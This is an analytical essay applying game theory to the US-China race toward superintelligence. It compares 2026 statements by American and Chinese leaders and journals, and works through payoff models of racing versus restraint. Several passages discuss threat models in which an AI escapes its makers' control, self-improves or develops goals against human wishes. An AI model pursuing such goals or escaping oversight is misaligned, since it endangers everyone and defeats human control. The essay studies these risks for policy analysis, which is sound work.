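# When rival states disagree about which game they are playing over advanced AI

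## The games that two rival states may think they are playing

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions in which each side's result depends on what the other side does. Political scientists have applied it to arms races and nuclear deterrence since the Cold War, and some writers now apply it to the rivalry between the United States and China over advanced AI. The prize in that rivalry is superintelligence, an AI system that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly all cognitive work. The first state to have one might gain a decisive military lead. It might also suffer a loss of control, in which the system acts against its makers' wishes and nobody can stop it. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, treat this as a harm to all states, since an escaped system threatens the rival too.

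Two rival states, A and B, can each race towards superintelligence or restrain themselves for safety. There are four possible outcomes: both restrain themselves, both race, only A races, or only B races. What A should do depends on how it ranks these outcomes, and two well-informed governments could rank them differently.

A payoff is a number that shows where an outcome falls in such a ranking. In most of the tables below, 3 marks a state's favourite outcome and 0 its least favourite. A's payoff comes first in each cell and B's second.

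### Prisoner's dilemma

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B restrains, A gets 2 by restraining and 3 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by restraining and 1 by racing. So A races in either case. A's best response to a move by B is the move that gives A the highest number against it. Racing is A's best response to both of B's moves, which makes it A's dominant move, and A can choose it without guessing what B will do. B's numbers mirror A's, so B races as well.

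Both states end up with a payoff of 1. This pair of moves is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither state can do better by changing only its own move. Both would prefer the payoff of 2 that mutual restraint brings, but that outcome is unstable because either state could get 3 by abandoning restraint while the other holds back.

AI fits this table only if winning alone is worth more than a safe standstill, even after the winner allows for the chance of losing control. Falling behind must also be the worst outcome, and a race must leave both states worse off than no race, through wasted money, neglected safety or a higher risk of war. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, written for the research institute RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) model a race of this kind to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thinking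 on most or all economically or militarily important tasks. Each country either keeps to a baseline pace or speeds up by taking resources away from risk reduction. When the advantage of being first outweighs the risks they perceive, both countries tend to speed up, and they can get stuck because neither gains by slowing down alone, even though both would gain by slowing down together.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a safety treaty would not hold because a state a few months behind might never catch up, making the temptation to break out of it too strong. In 2026, the writer Hunter Ash contrasted superintelligence with nuclear weapons. A state can build a bomb without firing it, and the threat of retaliation deters it from firing. Ash says that if superintelligence is dangerous at all, building it is the same act as firing it, so the loser has nothing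 left to retaliate with.

The table assumes that the two states choose once and at the same time. Repetition can make cooperation possible even in this game. Oye (1985) points out in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy* that players who expect to meet again must weigh today's gain from cheating against the cooperation they would lose later. But this works only if the payoffs stay roughly the same from one round to the next. Oye's examples are yearly military budgets, which fit this condition well, and a surprise attack, which fits it badly because it changes what everyone can do afterwards. Yearly spending on chips and data centres resembles the military budget, but a final sprint to superintelligence is probably more like the surprise attack, at least if the winner's lead is decisive.

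### Deadlock, and the trouble with "arms race"

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 1, 1 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

The only change from the previous game is that both states now prefer mutual racing to mutual restraint. Racing is still the dominant strategy for both, and mutual racing is still the only Nash equilibrium, but a treaty requiring mutual restraint would now make both states worse off.

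A government would see AI as a Deadlock if it thought the dangers were small and the benefits large, so that the world would be richer or healthier if both states raced than if neither did. Or it might expect to win. Deadlock can also be one-sided, since a clear favourite may prefer racing to a pause while the underdog would gladly stop.

How a player counts the danger can decide which of the two games it thinks it is playing. In the race game of *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), a player earns 2.4 points in a round for unsafe play against a safe opponent, 2 when both are unsafe, 1 when both are safe and 0.6 for safe play against an unsafe opponent, which is the payoff order of a deadlock. Over the whole race, two safe players can expect 59 points each, while two unsafe players can expect 68 each before allowing for the chance that accumulated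 risk wipes out their winnings. Once that chance passes about 13 per cent, two safe players can expect more over the whole race than two unsafe ones, even though unsafe play still earns more in each round.

People use the phrase "arms race" for both the prisoner's dilemma and deadlock. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 online essay by a philosophy teacher, treats the classic race to build nuclear weapons as a prisoner's dilemma. In its example, each side loses 1 by building, and a side that builds alone takes 2 from the other. If both build, each ends up 1 worse off and neither gains an advantage. Oye uses the same two superpowers to illustrate deadlock, arguing that conflict is inevitable if Washington and Moscow both prefer arms racing to arms control. Both readings predict that both sides will build, and they differ only on whether the two would prefer mutual restraint,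 so an observer who counts missiles or data centres cannot tell which game is being played. A negotiator needs to know, because an enforceable treaty would leave both sides better off in a prisoner's dilemma but would not help them in a deadlock.

A single sentence can contain the same ambiguity. Roussel and colleagues quote the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, which objected that a moratorium by one country alone would "delay innovation, empower bureaucracies, and hand an enormous advantage to China". If China stopped as well, only the last objection would disappear. Someone who gives enough weight to the other two would oppose a moratorium whatever China does, and so is in a deadlock.

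Oye passes on advice from the political scientist Harrison Wagner to consider deadlock first when explaining a conflict, before asking why the two sides missed a common interest. This seems a good habit, but deadlock is only the first explanation to check, because in a stag hunt two sides can miss a common interest that they do have.

### Stag hunt

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
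| **A races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

The name "stag hunt" comes from a parable by Jean-Jacques Rousseau. Hunters who all stay at their posts catch a stag and eat well. If one of them runs after a rabbit, he gets a small meal and the others get nothing.

In this table, A's best response to restraint is restraint, which gives it 3 rather than 2, and its best response to racing is racing, which gives it 1 rather than 0, so neither move is dominant. The game has two Nash equilibria, mutual restraint and mutual racing. Both states prefer mutual restraint, but they can still end up racing.

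Kenneth Waltz used the parable of the stag hunt in 1959 to show how states miss common goals. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, brought it into the study of the security dilemma, an idea that goes back to John Herz and Herbert Butterfield around 1950. In a security dilemma, many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe. In one of Jervis's examples, a navy large enough to guard Britain's shipping lanes was also large enough to menace any country with a coast, whatever Britain intended.

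(Usage varies here. Jervis himself worked with both the stag hunt and the repeated prisoner's dilemma, and some later authors use "security dilemma" for games of the second sort.)

Two states that both want to stop racing may continue because each doubts that the other will stop. Jervis lists several reasons to doubt a partner. The partner may not understand the situation, may fail to control an impulse, or may itself distrust someone else in the group. Voicing these doubts makes things worse, because a hunter who hears that the others doubt him has more reason to expect them to abandon the hunt. States also have the problem that today's leaders cannot bind their successors.

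How much trust restraint requires depends on how bad it is to restrain alone. If the payoffs are treated as real amounts and *q* is the probability that B restrains, A earns an average of 3*q* by restraining and 2*q* + (1 − *q*), or 1 + *q*, by racing. Restraint is the better bet when *q* is above one half. If the payoff for restraining alone is −10 instead of 0, A earns an average of 3*q* − 10(1 − *q*) by restraining, which beats racing only when *q* is above 11/12, or about 92 per cent. A state that is 90 per cent sure of its rival's good faith will then race. Jervis thought this fear of exploitation drives the security dilemma most strongly.

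Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2024), in *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding*, make the suspicion part of the game. Each player is either normal, with the preferences of a stag hunter, or a "bad type" that always takes the hostile action. If either player thinks the other is likely enough to be bad, the only equilibrium is conflict, even when both are normal. With the −10 payoff, a probability above one in twelve is enough. If A suspects B, A races, and B races too because it knows of A's suspicion and expects A to race.

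In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that this is the right table for superintelligence. The case for racing assumes that superintelligence would overpower any army. If so, they reply, it would be just as dangerous to its maker once out of control. A rival that saw it coming might also attack the data centres first, and a rushed project would neglect research on controlling what it builds. So a state that could trust its rival to hold back would hold back too.

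This argument assumes that states want survival above everything else. A state that wants supremacy for its own sake may still rank racing alone first, which puts it back in the prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman also show how a state that cares only about survival can end up building. Suppose the United States sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of its own system, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if America does not. If it also regards Chinese dominance as no better than loss of control, it will build. If it put the chance of China building at 5 per cent instead, it would wait.

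### The shared-suicide game

Some people think the AI race is so dangerous that a state gains nothing by joining it, even if its rival is already racing. Euronews (2024) quotes Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, as saying that the contest is "not actually an arms race" but "just a suicide race". This view has two versions, which differ on what a state should do once its rival has started racing.

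In the first version every additional racer adds to the danger.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 1, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Restraint is the dominant strategy in this game. By restraining instead of racing, A gets 3 rather than 2 if B restrains, and 1 rather than 0 if B races, so mutual restraint is the only Nash equilibrium. No treaty is needed, and A should hold back even while B races.

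Staying out of an AI race could be a state's best choice whatever its rival does if the loser's system could do as much harm as the winner's. If each project has an independent 30 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe, one project means a 30 per cent risk and two mean 51 per cent. When its rival is racing, a state that stays out spares everyone 21 percentage points of risk, and it must care about that more than about its own chance of winning. It must also dislike racing alone. If it would love to race alone and dreads only a race between two, the game is Chicken, named after the contest in which two drivers head straight at each other, and each side will try to scare the other into staying out.

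In the second version the first racer already dooms everybody.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 0 |
| **A races** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Tegmark's fuller wording, in Web Summit's *US and China will intervene to halt 'suicide race' of AGI*, describes this game, in which whoever gets AGI first will lose control of it and "ruin it for everyone". If B restrains, A should restrain too. If B races, A gets 0 either way and is indifferent. Restraint is therefore weakly dominant, meaning it is never worse than racing and sometimes better. But mutual racing is now a Nash equilibrium too, because a state that expects disaster anyway loses nothing by racing.

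The philosophy teacher's essay assumes that only the winner's system matters. Under that assumption, the indifference in this second version appears only when doom is certain. If there is even a small chance that B could control what it builds, a state that stays out risks living under B's rule. Joining the race then looks better than watching it, and the game is a stag hunt again.

A high risk of catastrophe does not by itself make a shared-suicide game. Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* argues that states may accept a high chance of disaster if they see certain defeat as the alternative and think defeat worse. Their choice depends heavily on how they rank extinction against subjection. Katzke and Futerman recall the physicist Arthur Compton, who considered the possibility that the first atomic test would destroy the atmosphere and thought it "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis"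 than to run that risk. A general who thought slavery as bad as extinction could agree with Compton's estimate of the danger and still order the test.

### A table with a missing cell

Jervis reprints part of a 1903 British army memorandum by W. G. Nicholson about railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. If Britain built a line to Seistan and Russia did nothing, Britain gained a defensive advantage. If Russia built and Britain did nothing, Russia gained an offensive one. If both built, the advantages cancelled out, but Britain had spent a good deal of money. Nicholson concluded that, on balance, Britain should build. Jervis notes that Nicholson left out the case in which neither side built.

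Without that cell, Nicholson could not have told a prisoner's dilemma from a stag hunt or a deadlock. A Russian planner who filled it in might have seen a bargain worth proposing, but Nicholson's table had no place for such an offer. Each of the four games above assumes that both players have the same table in mind, but the two sides may have different ones.

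## What American and Chinese leaders say the contest over AI is

To fill in a government's table, an outsider needs to know whether the government prefers joint restraint to a joint race, what it would do if its rival held back, and what it would do if its rival raced. The answers show which of the four games the government thinks it is playing. American and Chinese leaders spoke about AI often in 2026, and some of the answers can be found in what they said.

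### The American side

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI and acquire it. This nonbinding recommendation treated AGI as the single goal of the race. *Winning the Race*, the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, described a broader goal. It compared the contest with the space race and said the country with the largest AI ecosystem would set the world's standards and gain the economic and military benefits.

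Neither text compares a joint race with a joint halt. A commission could have made the same recommendation whether it feared AGI and saw a prisoner's dilemma or thought AGI harmless and saw a deadlock.

In September 2026 President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that his government would rename artificial intelligence "super intelligence" (Al Jazeera, *Trump hails 'very productive' talks with China's Xi*, 2026). He also signed an executive order to replace the old term (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 29 September 2026). An American official who speaks of super intelligence may therefore mean any AI, so the new name is not evidence that the government is aiming at systems far beyond human ability.

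Trump has been clearer in opposing a slowdown. On 26 September, the day after China's president, Xi Jinping, ended a state visit to Washington, Trump told reporters that the United States "is not going to be putting on brakes". Some American lawmakers and heads of large technology firms had agreed that AI development needed to slow because it could put humanity at risk. Al Jazeera's *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026) reported that Trump compared their fears to "hoaxes" such as climate change and said that they wanted to stop American progress "because we're leading China by a lot". He opposed working with China for the same reason: "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other."

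These remarks come closer to ranking the possible outcomes than the older documents do. If the danger is a hoax, joint restraint would sacrifice American progress without making the United States safer. If the United States is far ahead, it can also expect to win. Either belief would be enough to make the game a deadlock. Someone in a prisoner's dilemma would probably regret that both sides cannot stop, and Trump expressed no such regret.

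Trump's statements in October and November fit the deadlock reading less well than those in September. The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reports that at the start of October he again rejected such calls, but also announced a voluntary accord in which the leaders of six American technology companies addressed concerns about AI. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that on 19 November, at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, he opposed global rules that might constrain the technology. The next day he said that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails". *Trump on superintelligence*, by the blogger jacquesthibs (2026), also quotes him as saying of superintelligence that "it may be too super". A president who thought every fear about AI was a hoax would have little use for guardrails. How much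 this weakens the deadlock reading depends on what the guardrails are for, since a government can want rules against military accidents or criminal misuse and still see no reason to build more slowly.

### The Chinese side

Xi set out his position at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026. The state news agency Xinhua explained the speech to Chinese readers the next day in *Let AI Keep Improving the Well-being of All Humanity* (2026). Xi wants AI to drive growth in every industry and remain a trustworthy tool. To keep it controllable, he wants laws, technical monitoring, early warnings and emergency plans. He said that the development of AI should be a symphony of global cooperation, not one country's solo. China also promoted a new World AI Cooperation Organisation at the conference, based in Shanghai and meant to help poorer countries catch up.

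Yang Jianlei sets out this outlook more fully in *The Stronger AI Gets, the More We Need What?* (2026), published in the Party journal *Hongqi Wengao* ("Red Flag Manuscripts"). He treats AI as a tool of production in the Marxist sense, with no consciousness, values or moral responsibility of its own. He thinks myths about AI, including the panic over machines replacing people, could lead to strategic misjudgement. In his view, the world is moving from a race over model size to a contest over practical use, which would suit China because it has ample electricity, a complete industrial base and millions of factories in which to try out AI.

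Yang also acknowledges China's weaknesses. It still depends on others for high-end training chips, foreign firms control the main software frameworks, and Chinese researchers tend to improve on other people's breakthroughs. He calls the move "from following to leading" a key task. The emphasis on practical use may therefore be partly a matter of necessity, since a country short of chips has good reason to hope that the contest over scale is ending.

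The plainest objection to the word "race" appeared in English in the state magazine Beijing Review. *Beyond the AI 'race' metaphor* (2026), by the Brazilian social scientist Edemilson Paraná, argues that talk of a race can bring one about, because speeding up looks rational to both sides if each assumes that its own restraint will only let the other move ahead. Paraná describes a "technological security dilemma" in which American restrictions push China towards self-reliance, and Chinese advances then convince Washington that it needs more restrictions. He is an outside contributor, so the essay is better evidence of what Chinese editors like to show foreigners than of what ministers think. Xi made a milder case at the White House on 24 September. According to the Chinese foreign ministry's *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), he said that the two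 countries may compete but may "cooperate even more", and that they should draw on each other's strengths instead of guarding against each other.

The tone was different in an essay that a Beijing reading club published for Chinese readers on 23 September, the day Xi's visit began. In *From Technological Change to Global Governance*, Zhou Li (2026) writes that all the major countries see AI as a way to seize the commanding heights of future development and are competing fiercely for it. He writes in a heading that the contest between models (模型竞赛, which also translates as "model race") keeps escalating. He notes with some satisfaction that Kimi K3, a Chinese model, came fourth among 189 in an independent ranking, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, and that the gap with the United States keeps narrowing. Zhou is certainly describing a race, but his examples concern price, electricity and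 whether companies let others download their models, none of which requires the race to have an end point.

### The *Qiushi* article and the Chinese laboratories

On 16 November 2026, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the Chinese Communist Party's main theory journal, *Qiushi* ("Seeking Truth"), published an article about an "intelligence explosion". The term usually means a feedback loop in which AI systems build better AI systems ever faster. According to jacquesthibs's summary, the article warned that AI could then develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet.

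There are reasons to read the *Qiushi* article cautiously. The Chinese phrase 智能爆发 can also mean, more loosely, "intelligence burst", and some Chinese readers took it that way. Some readers may see the article as the journal's opinion rather than a change of policy. *Qiushi* also did not call for anyone to slow down.

Still, it differs greatly from Yang's article, which the same publishing house had printed in June. Yang wanted readers to stop thinking of AI as a quasi-person, while *Qiushi* raised the possibility that AI might turn against human wishes. The two do not strictly contradict each other, since a system can pursue a goal its makers dislike without being conscious.

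The idea had been reaching Chinese readers for some months. In August Tang Shiqi, dean of Peking University's School of International Studies, asked in a provincial Party journal whether people could remain masters of the world alongside something more intelligent than themselves. Tang (2026), *Answering the Questions of the AI Era*, describes intuition, morality and feeling as human strengths for now but leaves open whether that will last. Because AI learns from people, Tang expects relations with it to be complicated and dangerous until people treat one another better. In September *Global Times* reported three Anthropic researchers' warning that uncontrolled AI could destroy humanity within the decade. Cowhig (2026), *US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings*, includes a translation of the story.

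The heads of Chinese laboratories speak openly about recursive self-improvement, the process that would drive an intelligence explosion. According to jacquesthibs, Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". Jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies are becoming "AGI-pilled but not ASI-pilled", meaning that they expect AI to match human beings but have not absorbed the idea of artificial superintelligence.

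If that is right, it matters a good deal for the table. An engineer who expects progress to level off near human ability will see self-training as a way to save labour, while an American who expects no levelling off will see the same project as an attempt to reach superintelligence first. A laboratory could therefore be taking part in the race its rival fears without believing there is one.

### Two meetings and the records of them

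Trump and Xi met three times in 2026, in May, September and November. The two governments described the later meetings differently.

American and Chinese accounts of the September meeting agree on its substance but differ on what to call the new dialogue. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) and the White House both reported a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a dialogue that would meet by November. The White House called the dialogue a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), while Xinhua called it a dialogue on artificial intelligence. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the White House also said the two leaders had agreed to use the new term. China's foreign ministry would say only that it "respects" Trump's choice,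 according to CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026). The difference is small, but it shows how one side can report an agreement when the other was only being polite.

The American and Chinese accounts differed more in November. Trump announced the "joint guardrails" the day after the Shenzhen meeting. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported that his Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC the same day that both leaders wanted humans involved in military decisions that use AI. Neither point appears in Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the account on the Chinese government's website. It presents, as Xi's own proposal, that the two countries should coordinate more closely to guard against the safety risks of AI and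 ensure that it always remains under human control. The account says the "two sides agreed" only on an action plan for their relationship as a whole, and its report of Trump's remarks does not mention AI.

The versions are compatible. Bessent may have described a military application of the principle that Xi stated in general terms, and Chinese summaries of such meetings are often short. But a Chinese officer who had read only the Chinese account would not know that his government had promised anything about military decisions.

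Bessent's promise also leaves much open to interpretation. Faisal (2026), in *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI*, gives a fuller quotation, in which humans should be involved in "any military decisions" but the ban on autonomy covers only "major military actions". It is unclear how much involvement is enough. Späth (2026), in *The Great AI Game*, a paper for the Austrian Institute for International Affairs, describes how an American targeting system that used Anthropic's Claude helped planners choose more than 1,000 Iranian targets within 24 hours in February 2026, or about one every minute and a half. Humans were involved, but Späth doubts that anyone can review targets properly at that pace. At the end of November neither government had explained how the understanding would work, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of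 military AI*.

BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) noted that the United States had also tightened its limits on exports of advanced AI chips to China just before the Shenzhen meeting. Analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) counted the new limits among the tests of the détente. Export controls slow the rival but not the country that imposes them. They make sense in a deadlock or a prisoner's dilemma, and also in a stag hunt if one side distrusts the other, so they do little to show which game American officials think they are playing.

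### Which statements fit which game

The table below gives the closest match for each statement and the information that would be needed to confirm it.

| Statement | Closest game | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|
| US commission (2024) and AI Action Plan (2025) | Prisoner's dilemma or deadlock | Whether a joint halt would beat a joint race |
| Trump on brakes, September 2026 | Deadlock, as seen by the leader | What he would prefer if the lead vanished |
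| Trump and Bessent on guardrails, November 2026 | None, since the one specific limit is on use and not on speed | Whether limits on development could follow |
| Xi on growth and human control, July to November 2026 | A contest in diffusion, with some shared risks | Whether China would give up speed for safety |
| *Beijing Review* on the "race" metaphor | Stag hunt | Whether Chinese officials agree |
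| *Qiushi* on the intelligence explosion | Stag hunt or shared suicide | What China should do if the United States carries on |

Diffusion, meaning the spread of a technology through an economy, is a different game from the four in the previous section. Suppose each state can either spread AI through its industries or not. A state that spreads AI gains 2, plus another 1 if the other state does too, because they can trade and learn from each other. Both therefore spread it and get 3, the best result for each, so they face no dilemma and have nothing to negotiate. To an outside observer, this still looks a lot like a race, with new data centres, new models and large subsidies on both sides.

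There is little evidence that leaders see the contest as shared suicide. *Qiushi* described a danger that would fit that game, but no leader on either side said that his country should stop even if the other carried on. Nor did Trump or Xi say in these statements what he would do if the other country verifiably stopped, so the public record, like Nicholson's railway table, leaves out the case where both sides hold back.

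### Is China racing for superintelligence?

China may be racing but prefer not to say so. Späth argues that AI is "genuinely first-past-the-post" for both the United States and China, while other countries can manage without the best models. Zhou's reference to commanding heights, Yang's wish to lead and Zhipu's self-training model also suggest that China is racing. Al Jazeera reported in September that Xi, like Trump, had rebuffed calls from the American technology industry to slow down. But Späth's argument rests on the importance of frontier models, computing power and talent for global dominance. It may show why China ought to race if it wants dominance, but it does not show that Chinese leaders have decided to do so.

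Rapley (2026), in *America and China are stuck in different AI races*, takes the opposite view. He compares the Americans to sprinters and the Chinese to marathon runners. He thinks Beijing takes the dangers of AI more seriously than Washington does in many respects, but that it worries about job losses, cyberattacks, malicious use and political instability. According to Rapley, Beijing sees a system that improves itself and escapes its makers' control as an American problem, because American laboratories are closer to building one. In Beijing's view, the Americans can stop if they are worried about such a system, but China will continue its own work.

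A China with this attitude does not want to win a race to superintelligence, yet it keeps building whatever the United States does. An American planner who saw only the building would correctly conclude that racing was China's dominant move, but would misunderstand why. The attitude also depends on China being behind, because as its labs approach the frontier, the monster becomes a Chinese problem too.

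The remaining possibility is that China's view is changing. The best evidence is the *Qiushi* article and the essays and news stories that came before it. Xi's words at the summits are weaker evidence. He called for human control of AI in Shenzhen, but he had already done so in Washington, and the official commentary on his July speech included keeping AI safe and controllable. The description of the danger in a Party journal did change, from misuse and side effects to a threat to human survival.

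The last two readings can both be true. Chinese leaders may have spent most of 2026 thinking about factories and begun to worry about superintelligence late in the year. The case for a quiet race is stronger for the companies than for the leadership, because the laboratory heads say openly that they want AI to improve itself. It is much less clear whether Party leaders see that ambition as a race for superintelligence.

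### From words to payoffs

All of this assumes that leaders say roughly what they think, but they have reasons not to. In the prisoner's dilemma, the deadlock, the stag hunt and the first version of the shared-suicide game, A does better when B restrains, whatever A does. In the deadlock table, for example, a racing A gets 3 if B restrains and 2 if B races. So a government has a motive to talk its rival into restraint in all of these games, including the ones in which it plans to race, and its calls for cooperation don't show which game it thinks it is playing.

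American and Chinese leaders may also speak differently because of their positions in the race, even if they see the same game. The country that is behind gains from dialogue and shared knowledge, while the country that is ahead gains from keeping its secrets. Xi asked for more cooperation, and Trump refused it because he was "leading by a lot". If China took the lead, the two might reverse their positions on cooperation.

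Statements to a home audience are less likely to be bargaining, but domestic politics can still distort them. Trump dismissed the danger while arguing with Americans who wanted regulation, which gave him a reason to play it down and to exaggerate the American lead. *Qiushi*'s readers are mainly Party officials, so its warning was probably not meant to trick Americans into slowing down. It may still have had a domestic purpose, since an article about AI escaping human control also makes a case for closer Party supervision of AI companies.

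The payoff tables assign each state a single set of numbers, although people within each state disagree about AI. In September 2026 the American president ruled out brakes on AI, while lawmakers and company heads wanted them. Zhou, writing from China, saw a deep conflict inside the American government over who should control AI. He noted that the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" even though the American military was reportedly using generative AI to choose targets in Iran. Chinese positions also varied within a single year, from Yang's view of AI as a production tool to *Qiushi*'s description of it as a threat to survival and Zhipu's work on a self-training model.

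Such a state may have no consistent ranking. For example, its army might rank racing alone first, then joint restraint, then a joint race. Its diplomats might rank joint restraint first, then a joint race, and racing alone last because it would isolate the country. Its industry ministry might rank a joint race first because it keeps foreign customers and suppliers in business, then racing alone, then joint restraint.

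If the three offices vote on two outcomes at a time, the army and the industry ministry choose racing alone over joint restraint, the army and the diplomats choose joint restraint over a joint race, and the diplomats and the industry ministry choose a joint race over racing alone. The majority preferences form a cycle even though each office has a clear ranking, a problem the Marquis de Condorcet described in 1785. Governments seldom settle such matters by majority vote, but if a leader listens to whichever two offices agree, the preference the government gives a rival who asks will depend on which two outcomes it compared last.

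## How a belief about danger turns one game into another

The prisoner's dilemma, the stag hunt and the shared-suicide game can be regions of a single model. The technology, the rival and the prize stay the same, and a state moves from one game to the next as it comes to believe that losing control would be worse. Trump's remark about hoaxes and the warning in *Qiushi* would then fall at different points on the same scale of perceived danger.

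### Enmity between teams

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built an early model of an AI race that later writers still use as a starting point. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's level of safety is the probability that its AI works as intended. If the AI fails, everyone suffers a disaster.

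A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival's AI works, the team's payoff depends on its enmity towards that rival. At an enmity of 0, the rival's success is as good as the team's own. At 1, the rival's success is as bad as a disaster, and at 0.5 it is halfway between the two.

Each team reduces safety until the better chance of winning no longer outweighs the extra risk. If two teams have an enmity of 1, capabilities that can fall anywhere between 0 and 1.5, and no knowledge of either team's capability, each chooses a safety level of 0.75, which leaves a 25 per cent risk of disaster. Adding a third team raises the risk to 50 per cent. With only two teams, halving the enmity to 0.5 eliminates the risk.

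In this example, more information raises the risk from 50 per cent, when each team knows only its own capability, to 52 per cent, when both teams know everything. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble, and a strong team that sees a rival close behind has a reason to cut corners. But the model leaves out war, and ignorance is probably less safe for armed states than for laboratories. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so two rivals could go to war because both expected to win.

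A team may have low enmity because it would not much mind a rival's success, or because it thinks disaster so terrible that a rival's success looks mild by comparison. The enmity value and the team's behaviour are the same in both cases.

### Three games from one formula

Roussel and colleagues replace the sliding scale of safety with two policies. A state that races has a safety level of 0.85, so if it wins, there is a 15 per cent chance that its system escapes control. A state that restrains itself has a safety level of 1. They base the rough figure of 15 per cent on surveys of AI researchers. In one survey, between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an outcome this bad.

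The model's term for restraint is a "pause" or "moratorium", but a state that pauses can still win because it continues towards superintelligence, more slowly and with full precautions. If both states pause, one of them still reaches it safely.

Four quantities describe the rest of the contest:

- The capability gap, Δ, is the leader's advantage. It is 0 when the two states are level.
- The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0 to 1. A safe winner gets 1 and the loser gets 1 − W, so at W = 1 the winner takes everything.
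- The cost of an uncontrolled system, C, falls on both states, and each gets −C.
- Technological uncertainty, σ, determines how easily luck can overturn an advantage.

When both states choose the same policy, the leader wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)), which is one half when they are level. A state that races against a restrained rival gains 0.15 of capability and gives up the same amount of safety. If the two start level and σ is 0.2, racing raises its chance of winning from 50 to 68 per cent and lowers its rival's to 32 per cent.

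A state's average payoff adds up what it gets from its own wins and from its rival's wins, allowing each time for the chance of catastrophe. Suppose that A and B are level, W is 1 and σ is 0.2. If both restrain themselves, A averages 0.5. If A races alone, it wins 68 per cent of the time and then averages 0.85 − 0.15C, which comes to about 0.58 − 0.10C overall. Restraint is the better reply to restraint when C is above

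0.5 × (1 − e^(−0.75)) / 0.15 − 1 ≈ 0.76.

If B races, A averages about 0.32 − 0.10C by holding back and 0.425 − 0.15C by racing. Holding back is better when C is above

0.5 × 0.85 × (e^(0.75) − 1) / 0.15 − 1 ≈ 2.16.

The 0.75 in both formulas is the 0.15 of safety that a racer gives up, divided by σ. The table shows A's average payoff at three values of C, one below both thresholds, one between them and one above both.

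| C | Both restrain | Only A races | Both race | Only B races | A's game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.35 | 0.27 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 1.5 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.20 | 0.17 | Stag hunt |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.27 | −0.03 | 0.02 | Shared-suicide game |

At C = 3, the payoffs have the same order as in the shared-suicide game in which every additional racer adds to the danger. If B races, staying careful rather than racing lowers A's chance of winning from 50 to 32 per cent, but it also lowers the risk of catastrophe from 15 to about 10 per cent, because a careful winner causes none. A state that fears catastrophe enough will stay careful even if its rival races.

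When W is 1, victory is worth 1, defeat 0 and catastrophe −C, so C measures how much worse catastrophe is than defeat. The general who thought slavery as bad as extinction has a C of 0 and is in a prisoner's dilemma. Arthur Compton, who thought extinction far worse than slavery, has a very high C and would hold back whatever the enemy did.

Between the thresholds, A's choice depends on how far it trusts B. At C = 1, A should restrain itself only if it thinks B is at least about 70 per cent likely to do the same. The required probability falls to about 30 per cent at C = 1.5 and about 6 per cent at C = 2. So a state that fears catastrophe more needs less trust in its rival to restrain itself, even while the game remains a stag hunt.

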